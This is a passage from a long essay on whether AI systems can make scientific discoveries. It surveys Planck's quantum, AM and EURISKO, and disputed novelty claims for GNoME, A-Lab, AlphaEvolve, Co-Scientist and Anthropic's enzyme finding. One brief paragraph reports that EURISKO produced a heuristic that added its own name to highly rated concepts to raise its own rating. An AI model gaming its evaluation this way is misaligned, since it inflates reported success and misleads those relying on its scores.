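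A hypothesis drawn from papers can be no more reliable than the findings it combines. In the mid-1990s, studies had reported that women who took oestrogen were less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser looked for mechanisms that might explain this, and suggested investigating oestrogen's antioxidant activity. In 2003 a large randomised trial found that oestrogen combined with progestin roughly doubled the risk of dementia in women aged 65 and over. Researchers still dispute whether earlier treatment helps, but the effect that Swanson and Smalheiser hoped to explain may not exist.

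Combining two true findings can also suggest a false link. Swanson and colleagues give the example of "ischemia", a restricted blood supply. An article on magnesium might use the word for the heart and an article on migraine for the brain, so the shared word would not show that the mechanism is the same. A language model is more likely to distinguish the two uses, but it can't recover failed experiments that nobody published.

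Old texts can still lead to a major discovery. In 1969 Tu Youyou took charge of a search for malaria drugs in traditional Chinese medicine. Her team collected about 2,000 recipes and tested extracts from some 200 herbs. Sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results. Tu then reread a fourth-century text that recommended soaking the herb in water and wringing out the juice, and she guessed that heating had been destroying the active ingredient. Extraction at a lower temperature led to artemisinin, for which she shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

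The texts suggested the herb and gave a clue to the method, but a shared word would not have revealed why the wringing mattered. A language model might well notice this if someone asked why the extracts kept failing. That would still be only part of the discovery, which also required the Chinese government to choose the problem and her team to do the experiments.

The method also depends on existing concepts. Fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's all had names before Swanson connected them. Arrowsmith can connect only terms that appear in titles, and the Berkeley network could rank only materials that the abstracts mentioned. Language models can describe combinations that no paper contains, as in the training example, but each part of that hypothesis came from earlier work.

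## Whether a machine can invent new scientific concepts

Some discoveries need a concept that nobody has yet written down, so they cannot come from connecting published findings. The deepest of them involve an ontology change, in which scientists replace the basic categories of their field. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and that a revolution changes the framework, the meanings of its terms and the standards for a good answer. If such a change required general intelligence, the necessity claim would be true of every discovery that depends on an ontology change.

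### How Planck's formula changed its subject

In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain how much energy a hot body radiates at each frequency. He pictured the body as a collection of tiny oscillators, and looked for a relation between an oscillator's average energy, U, and its entropy, a measure of disorder. One quantity in this relation, R, was proportional to U if Wilhelm Wien's formula was right, and Wien's formula worked well at high frequencies. That October Heinrich Rubens told Planck about new measurements at low frequencies, which implied that R was proportional to U². Planck added the two terms together and got

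U = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where ν is the frequency, T the temperature, k a constant now named after Ludwig Boltzmann, and h a new constant whose value came from the data. The formula fitted the measurements at all frequencies. A program that searched for formulas, as BACON did, could have found it once somebody had supplied U and R, since adding two simple expressions is a short search.

Planck did not want his formula to remain a lucky guess, so in December he presented a derivation. He divided the energy into equal portions of size hν and counted the ways of sharing them among the oscillators. The modern version of the argument is simpler. Suppose that an oscillator can only have energy 0, ε, 2ε and so on, and that the probability of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). Its average energy is then ε/(e^(ε/kT) − 1), which is Planck's formula if ε = hν. When ε is a tenth of kT, the average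 is 0.95 kT, close to the kT it would have if any energy were possible. When ε is ten times kT, the average is about 0.0005 kT, because the oscillator seldom has enough energy for even one portion. High-frequency oscillators therefore contribute almost nothing, whereas the older physics gave every oscillator an average of kT and so predicted unlimited radiation.

In October 1900, Planck's h was just a number that made his radiation formula fit the data, but after he derived the formula, h set the size of a portion of energy. No measurement of the radiation could distinguish these two interpretations, so a program that scored formulas by their fit would have had no reason to prefer the second. That reason came from other problems. Einstein used portions of energy in 1905 to explain how light frees electrons from metals, and in 1907 to explain why cold solids need so little heat to warm them.

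The change also took several people and several years. Boltzmann had divided energy into portions in 1877 as an aid to counting, then let their size shrink to zero. Planck kept the size at hν. In a 1978 book, Kuhn argued that Planck did not yet believe that the oscillators could only have certain energies, and that Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were the first to see this, some years later. Other historians disagree. On either account, physicists could state the new assumption in their old language but found it hard to take seriously.

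### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built the first well-known program meant to invent concepts. AM, from his 1976 doctoral work at Stanford, started with about 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and some 250 heuristics for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. Once it had numbers and multiplication, it defined the divisors of a number. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, so it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians already knew both conjectures, and AM could not prove anything.

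AM ran out of good ideas soon after reaching number theory, and Lenat blamed its heuristics, which he had written with sets in mind. He therefore let his next program, EURISKO, rewrite its own heuristics. It designed the fleets Lenat used to win a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, and he won again with its help in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. EURISKO's ability to change itself also caused trouble. One heuristic it produced added its own name to the list of creators of any highly rated concept, which raised the heuristic's rating.

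In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's accounts of AM and found them inconsistent. Lenat described AM in general terms as a simple program that applied broad heuristics uniformly, but the details suggested special-purpose code at some crucial steps. AM reached the concept of number through an operation called "canonize", which Ritchie and Hanna suspected Lenat had designed for that purpose. His accounts also left unclear how much he had steered the program while it ran.

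Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different diagnosis in the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by making small changes to old ones. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then repeating the process on the rest. If AM deletes the check on the first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp owes much to mathematical logic, so a short Lisp program has a good chance of being mathematically meaningful. As AM's concepts grew longer, small changes to them mostly produced nonsense.

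Much of AM's apparent creativity therefore came from its language, and much of BACON's came from its data. But this is also encouraging, because even blind variation can produce a useful concept in a language that suits the subject. The hard part is finding such a language for a science whose old one no longer works.

Researchers in inductive logic programming, a field that develops programs for learning logical rules from examples, studied a more exact version of the problem. They call it predicate invention, a predicate being a property or relation that a rule can mention. In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described CIGOL, a program that invented predicates and asked a person to accept and name them. Suppose that a program knows who is whose mother and father, and has to learn what a great-grandparent is. Without a word for "parent", it needs eight rules, one for each sequence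 of mothers and fathers. If it invents a relation p, it needs three:

p(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

p(X, Y) if father(X, Y)

great-grandparent(X, Y) if p(X, V) and p(V, W) and p(W, Y)

Later systems, such as Metagol, need no person to approve the invention, but people supply templates for the rules. The invented relation here is only an abbreviation, but invention can do more. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that some theories that take infinitely many statements in one vocabulary need only finitely many in a larger one. Even so, the programs have mostly rediscovered relations that people already use. King wrote in 2026 that it is still unresolved how a machine can transform its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

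### The Einstein test

David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, and four co-authors proposed a test in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. Testers would choose a past breakthrough, such as special relativity, and give a machine only what people knew before it. They would also state the problems that scientists of the time faced, while trying not to reveal which facts later proved crucial. The machine could ask for experiments, and a team of experts would supply any result obtainable in that period. To pass, it would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. Harel and his co-authors leave open how many breakthroughs a machine would have to reproduce.

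Demis Hassabis proposed a more specific version in 2026, which is to train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s. The machine would have most of the ideas it needed, but it would still have to take the very large step of treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime. A cutoff of 1904 would be a harder test of concept change.

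Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that language models will fail to invent new scientific concepts. Einstein described discovery in a letter as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from the axioms. Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and are fast becoming good at deduction, but have no mechanism for the jump. He also rejects the common theory that creativity consists of compressing data, or finding a short description that covers many observations. He argues that this theory cannot explain general relativity, because there were so few observations to compress.

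Scarce data do not rule out search, though they are a good objection to learning from data alone. The Ruffian, a newsletter that discusses Zahavy's paper, compares great scientists' deep convictions to search heuristics. Kepler believed that the Sun must be central, and Michael Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect a unity behind apparently separate forces. Einstein demanded that the laws of physics take the same form for every observer, which excluded most of the theories he might have considered. A person could give a machine such a demand, but a machine that had to arrive at it by itself would need a reason to prefer it to the many convictions that led nowhere, including Kepler's own belief that the regular solids set the spacing of the planets' orbits.

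### Trials with old text

Testing whether a machine can invent a scientific concept requires a model that has never read about that concept. Michael Hla trained one on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations from the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. He reported that its output sometimes included the statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and even a suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But he thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully.

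Small leaks of post-1900 knowledge could explain such flashes. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version of the model, and states that the standard version, apparently the one in Hla's report, "includes some post-1900 data". Even the strict version goes through a final stage of reinforcement learning, called "discovery RL", which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If whoever sets the rewards knows how physics turned out, this training can pass on part of the answer without any modern documents.

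A prompt can also give away part of a discovery. In 1905 Einstein had to notice that one odd result, that brighter light does not make electrons leave a metal any faster, mattered more than many others. Anyone who writes a prompt presenting this result beside two or three equally famous ones has already made that selection for the machine. Harel et al. acknowledge this danger but can offer only careful wording as a safeguard.

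When it appeared, talkie was the largest model of this kind, with 13 billion adjustable weights trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they filtered out documents containing anachronisms, but that the model still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used modern Claude models to judge its answers in training and to generate practice conversations, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour.

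Old text has other problems as training data. People have to scan it from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. An English collection also leaves out most of the German papers in which Planck and Einstein published, so a model trained only on English text up to 1911 would miss much of the physics Einstein knew.

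Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question but cannot answer it with talkie, because its training texts extend fifteen years past general relativity. They suggest testing later ideas instead, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but have not reported such a test. In their closest experiment, they gave models trained on the old texts examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models succeeded only with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In the best case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This takes some grasp of what an inverse is, but it is very far from inventing a new concept.

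The trials so far are weak evidence either way, since a small model may fail because of its size or succeed because later text leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Models that can handle research-level physics are trained on much more text, most of it recent.

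Two other approaches avoid the need for old text. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's special terms, so that a model cannot simply recall the solution. But the person who writes the puzzle has already framed the problem. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built a simple AI scientist called Albert to explore virtual worlds whose laws differ from ours. Nobody has published the laws of an invented world, so leakage is much less likely. But the designers have to write those laws, so the concepts Albert needs may already be familiar to people and to models trained on human writing.

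### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and three colleagues tested whether learning to predict well leads a model to the underlying concept. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas were nothing like this, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have learned many local regularities that were good enough for prediction.

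The training gave this network no reason to learn a physical law, though sceptics cite the result as evidence that networks cannot. Kepler's laws also predict orbits well without using the concept of force. Newton's concept was useful because it explained falling bodies and tides as well as planets, just as Planck's portions of energy helped explain the behaviour of electrons and cold solids. A network trained only to predict orbits gains nothing from a concept that also covers other phenomena. The result is good evidence that accurate prediction does not prove understanding, but only weak evidence about what a system trained on several kinds of phenomena would learn.

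### The quantum-gravity preprint

In November 2026, a physicist used a leading general-purpose model to work on a major unsolved problem, how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, claims to provide a theory that does this for empty space. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he works at OpenAI, though he signed the paper from Stanford. He reportedly worked on the project for months, using about 400 million tokens with GPT-6 Astra, which helped with some of the calculations and proofs.

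Chandrasekaran considers a region of spacetime whose boundary consists of paths of light. He solves Einstein's constraints on that boundary with classical physics, then turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones. As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He gets a finite number, whereas the usual method, which expands the answer in powers of the strength of gravity, gives infinity. He also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations as an approximation.

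Oppenheim (2026), a physicist at University College London, replies in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity. He considers the classical part sound, but he expects the quantum theory to depend on which of several ways a physicist picks to solve the constraints first. He adds that the entropy does not come from counting the black hole's microscopic states, and that the argument for recovering Einstein's equations uses an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

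Oppenheim and Chandrasekaran disagree most directly about the paper's axioms. Oppenheim says Chandrasekaran assumes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom and never shows that any theory satisfies his axioms. Chandrasekaran does argue in an appendix that his theory satisfies them. Part of that argument relies on an earlier proof that a bounded region has only finitely many independent quantum states, and Oppenheim says that proof is circular.

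Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against them. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and leaves out the other seven. He did not check every detail of their work, so the tally deserves less weight than his own objections.

Others were harsher. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit called the paper worthless and an OpenAI publicity stunt, and that the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypothesis in it. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder and said the paper contains calculations that would have taken years before AI. The results it recovers were already known. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All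 Of Physics* (2026), published a few days before the preprint, Farmer had argued that explaining a known result counts for less than predicting a new one. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like the software that checks mathematical proofs, so he expects more false alarms of this kind.

Even if the theory proved correct, it would be weak evidence that a machine can invent concepts. Its main ingredients, including the light-path boundaries and the turning of classical quantities into quantum ones, come from earlier physics. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, says the acknowledgements do not specify which work the model did. In October, discussing a different paper, Chandrasekaran described a division of labour in which the scientist chooses the question and physical assumptions and judges the answers, while agents calculate, try alternatives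 and review arguments. If he worked the same way here, the conceptual choices were his.

Astra is good at calculation. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes 50 unpublished research-level problems that would each take a leading expert most of a day. Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average, and several answers that physicists first marked wrong turned out to be right. However, the problems tested the use of known methods.

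### Is concept change still search?

Simon would reply that inventing a concept is a search in a richer language, and the history partly supports him. "Energy comes in portions of hν" was a short statement that any physicist of 1900 could have written down. But a richer language makes the search much longer. Ten building blocks can fill five places in 100,000 ways, and twenty can fill ten places in about ten trillion. People use analogy and conviction to skip most of those possibilities. A model trained on a whole science may learn some of the same shortcuts, as AlphaZero learned which moves to ignore.

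Judging the candidates is harder, because Kuhn's revolutions change the standards too. A program like STAHLp, which repairs a contradiction by changing its other beliefs as little as possible, would have rejected the idea that energy comes in fixed portions as long as a smaller change resolved the contradiction. To accept the idea, a system would have to recognize that one strange assumption solves several unrelated problems. A programmer could write that standard down in advance, such as by having the system prefer the theory that explains radiation, the release of electrons by light and the heat capacity of cold solids with the fewest assumptions. The system would need to know a lot of physics, and something would have to bring those three problems together, but neither requires the ability to learn everything a person can. Concept change therefore looks like a very difficult kind of search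 rather than a different activity. This is a judgement about what is possible, since no machine has yet done it in a real science.

Much Nobel-winning work has not needed new basic categories. Alfred Nobel's will specifies a "discovery or invention" in physics and a "discovery or improvement" in chemistry. Planck's and Shechtman's prizes did reward a change of basic categories, in Shechtman's case because crystallographers rewrote their definition of a crystal in 1992 to include materials like his. But Domagk's drug, Yamanaka's four genes, Tu's artemisinin and AlphaFold all solved problems that scientists could already state, as did the blue light-emitting diode, which won the 2014 physics prize. The citation for Einstein's prize named his law of the photoelectric effect but not relativity. So even if only a general intelligence could replace a science's basic categories, a specialised machine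 might still make a discovery of Nobel rank.

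## Disputed novelty in materials, algorithms and drug candidates

A discovery has to be new, even if it doesn't change a science's basic categories. In recent years developers have announced new crystals, algorithms, drug candidates and enzymes, and specialists have disputed how new most of them are. The two sides often have different kinds of novelty in mind.

A result is new to the system if the system worked it out instead of retrieving it. BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law was new only in this sense. A result is new to the world as an instance if nobody had found that particular crystal, molecule or formula before, however much it resembles known ones. It is new as an idea if it gives a field a principle it lacked. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* gives continental drift and special relativity as examples of discoveries that took imagination,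 and reports cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that such discoveries require unconventional thinking.

A result can also be new to the world but already in the system's training data. A model trained on a scientist's private drafts could report an unpublished finding that it had not worked out itself.

### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a specialised system that predicts which inorganic crystals are stable. It made many candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones, and the network was then trained further on the results.

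The team counted a crystal as stable if its energy was lower than that of any mixture of competing compounds made from the same atoms. About 2.2 million candidates passed this test against the compounds already on record, and about 380,000 still passed when the team also compared the candidates with one another. In its announcement, DeepMind described the 2.2 million as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

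Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a critique of the list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds. Thousands contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements too scarce for any ordinary use. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", which to a materials scientist means things with a function, and proposed "crystalline inorganic compounds" instead.

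DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, according to the paper). These matches are good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but they do little to show discovery, because the other laboratories made the crystals without GNoME's help. The remaining entries may well include many new crystals, but somebody has to make them to find out, and if Cheetham and Seshadri are right, nobody has much reason to make most of them.

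### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by Gerbrand Ceder's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, did try to make some predicted compounds. The group published its results at the same time as the GNoME paper. It targeted 58 compounds that calculations had marked as stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to heat them, and robots did the mixing and heating. Other software identified the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that the regular spacing of a crystal's atoms produces. If a recipe failed, an algorithm chose another. The group reported making 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days.

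Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed the diffraction patterns and concluded, in a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated fitting of the patterns unreliable. The predictions were also at fault, because the calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas similar atoms in real solids often share positions at random. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, have the same structure and mix in any proportion. A calculation that puts three magnesium atoms and one nickel atom in a repeating order predicts a compound, Mg₃NiO₄, but heating the ingredients may produce only the familiar disordered mixture. An ordered crystal would normally show extra, weak peaks in its diffraction pattern. Leeman and colleagues found no good evidence of such ordering, and thought that most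 of the products were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did carry out the recipes, but it doesn't support the claim to new compounds, which depended on the analysis that the critics had attacked. The A-Lab's automated loop relied on an evaluator that could not distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones, so it counted known compounds as new and could not detect the error. A human chemist with the same software might have made the same mistake, but would probably have asked a crystallographer before announcing 41 compounds.

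### Programs that improve programs

Novelty is easier to establish for algorithms, because a computer can check the result exactly. The best-known result from FunSearch, a program-search system that DeepMind also published in 2023, concerns cap sets. There are 6,561 strings of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three of these strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these strings that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be.

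People wrote most of the program, which went through the strings in order of priority and kept each one that completed no line with those already chosen. The language model wrote only the short function that assigned the priorities, and the score was the size of the final set. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, when the largest known had 496.

Nobody seriously disputes that this cap set was new, and the system could not have copied it from its training data. It was less clearly a new idea, since mathematicians had long built large cap sets by exploiting symmetry. However, the system's output was a readable program. In a related problem, the mathematicians on the team noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to get a better result, so that idea came from the system and the mathematicians together.

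DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works in the same way but can rewrite much longer programs. The company reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%, so most of its successes were new only to the system. Its most prominent new result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers.

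The ordinary method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be applied twice to 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. DeepMind presented 48 as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

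Critics soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had needed only 48 in 1968. His trick rewrites the product of a row x and a column y:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) − (y₁y₂ + y₃y₄)

One of the last two brackets depends only on the row and the other only on the column, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. That takes two multiplications for each of the four rows and four columns, or 16. The first two terms take two more for each of the 16 entries, or 32. The total is 48, which Abraham Waksman reduced to 46 in 1970.

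Multiplying out the first bracket gives y₂x₂, but the formula needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods, unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, fail when the entries are blocks. Multiplying 16×16 matrices takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications if AlphaEvolve's method is used on the blocks and again inside them, compared with 2,401 by repeating Strassen's. The older methods can help only at the last stage, once the entries are plain numbers. The AlphaEvolve team replies in its paper that the earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied recursively.

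The reply is correct, and the claim holds for 4×4 matrices with complex entries and a method that works on blocks. The kind of arithmetic also matters, because in 2022 another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A headline saying that AI had beaten a 56-year-old record left out these conditions. Within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs no complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's method is thus a new instance within a framework that Strassen's generation created, and other people have built on it.

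### A drug candidate and its relative

The first widely reported dispute of this kind concerned drug candidates. In 2019 the AI drug-design company Insilico Medicine reported that its software had designed inhibitors of DDR1, an enzyme linked to organ scarring, in 21 days, and that the whole project, including synthesis and testing, took 46 days. The team made six of the molecules, found that four blocked the enzyme in a test tube, and tested one in mice.

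Patrick Walters and Mark Murcko, two experienced drug designers, pointed out in 2020 that the best molecule closely resembled ponatinib, a leukaemia drug that chemists already knew blocked DDR1. They asked that papers of this kind show each generated molecule beside the most similar ones in the training data. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, and the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik published a reply defending the work. The molecule was new in the sense that nobody had made it before, but a medicinal chemist might have reached it by modifying ponatinib in ordinary ways, so the strongest part of the claim was about speed.

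Insilico's later results came from a different project. Its software identified TNIK, an enzyme that researchers had studied mainly in cancer, as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The software also helped to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK. In 2025 the company and its collaborators reported a 12-week trial in 71 patients in China. Patients on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. The benefit is uncertain because each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. The trial also cannot settle the argument about the DDR1 molecule's originality, because a drug can work even if it closely copies a known one.

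### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist is a general system, unlike GNoME or Insilico's early software. The Economist describes it as several copies of the Gemini chatbot that generate, consider and improve hypotheses. In an early test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it about a puzzle that his group had solved but not yet published. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that build their own virus-like shells and spread to other cells. The puzzle was how the same stretches came to be in quite different species, since such particles can usually enter only a narrow range of bacteria.

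Penadés's group had found that the shells take tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which cells a particle can attach to, so a shell that can use many kinds can enter many species. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days, while the group's work had taken about a decade. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

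*New Scientist* then reported that a 2023 paper from the same group, available to Co-Scientist, had already shown that these elements take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

His answer accurately describes literature-based discovery. By that description, the hypothesis was new to the system and briefly unpublished, but it was not new to the world, since Penadés already had the experiments. The decade is also a misleading comparison, because most of that time was spent establishing the facts that Co-Scientist read and proving the answer. Penadés told the BBC that the system had offered other hypotheses, including one that his group had never considered and had begun to investigate. If that one holds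 up, it will be stronger evidence than the match that made the news.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Unlike in the other disputes, the earlier work in the dispute that began in September 2026 was private. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

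Anthropic had told about 950 Claude agents to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the agents took 21 hours to gather more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, pick out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrow these to about 20. One agent, reading the DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs mainly in phages and also includes a gene for a protein of unknown function.

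Data from a 2022 experiment by other scientists and Anthropic's own laboratory tests in *E. coli* bacteria given the repeats both showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. Nobody has shown what the RNAs do, whether the enzyme is active, or whether the system can edit genes as CRISPR does.

The preprint makes a more careful case than the announcement. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary genome-search software sorts its finds by features listed in advance, so it misses oddities not on the list. Experts catch these by eye, but they cannot examine billions of sequences. The agents' records show that Claude read the raw sequence and remarked on the repeats, and the team traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Bisht and colleagues had cited evidence that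 language models miss anomalies, but here one apparently noticed an anomaly without being told what to look for.

Many biologists thought the achievement was small. According to *Newsroom America*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a widely shared post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is in working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more positive about the autonomy. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the AI was given a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. He added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

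Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection, saying his group had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its research with Claude, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the group identified the sequences in 2022 and called them jumbotrons, after the very large "jumbo" phages that carry them. He classes them as retrons, a known kind of bacterial system, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. The group had not published any of this, even as a preprint. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group found the associated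 RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, by analysing the same 2022 experiment.

Mestre had given Claude drafts of his thesis and access to shared files. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and that he thought it more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he points out that Anthropic confined the agents to one family of enzymes and says that experts prepared the data in advance. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the first author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing.

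Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and had claimed as new only the repeats and the extra protein around it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that, by early October, nobody had established that Mestre's work had influenced the result.

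Coincidence is a third explanation, and quite a likely one. Both groups were studying the same well-known family of enzymes, and both could use the same public data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. However, the agents' records cannot rule out a leak, because they show how Claude noticed the repeats but not whether its training had made it more likely to find them interesting. Only Anthropic holds the records that could settle this, so outsiders have to take its word that the result was new to the system. If Mestre's account is right, other researchers already knew of the finding, although it had not been published. The idea of investigating unusual repeats was not new either, since Anthropic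 itself notes that scientists first noticed CRISPR as one.

About six weeks later the company announced a second result, which raised the same questions. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and whose function is still unknown. The search found them in 29 large groups of bacteria and in phages. Anthropic's staff tested the candidates in *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded protein that they could purify, and seven of these formed vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said that earlier research had pointed to such proteins in bacteria and phages, and that the real advance was the experimental proof. Leonard Rome, who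 discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

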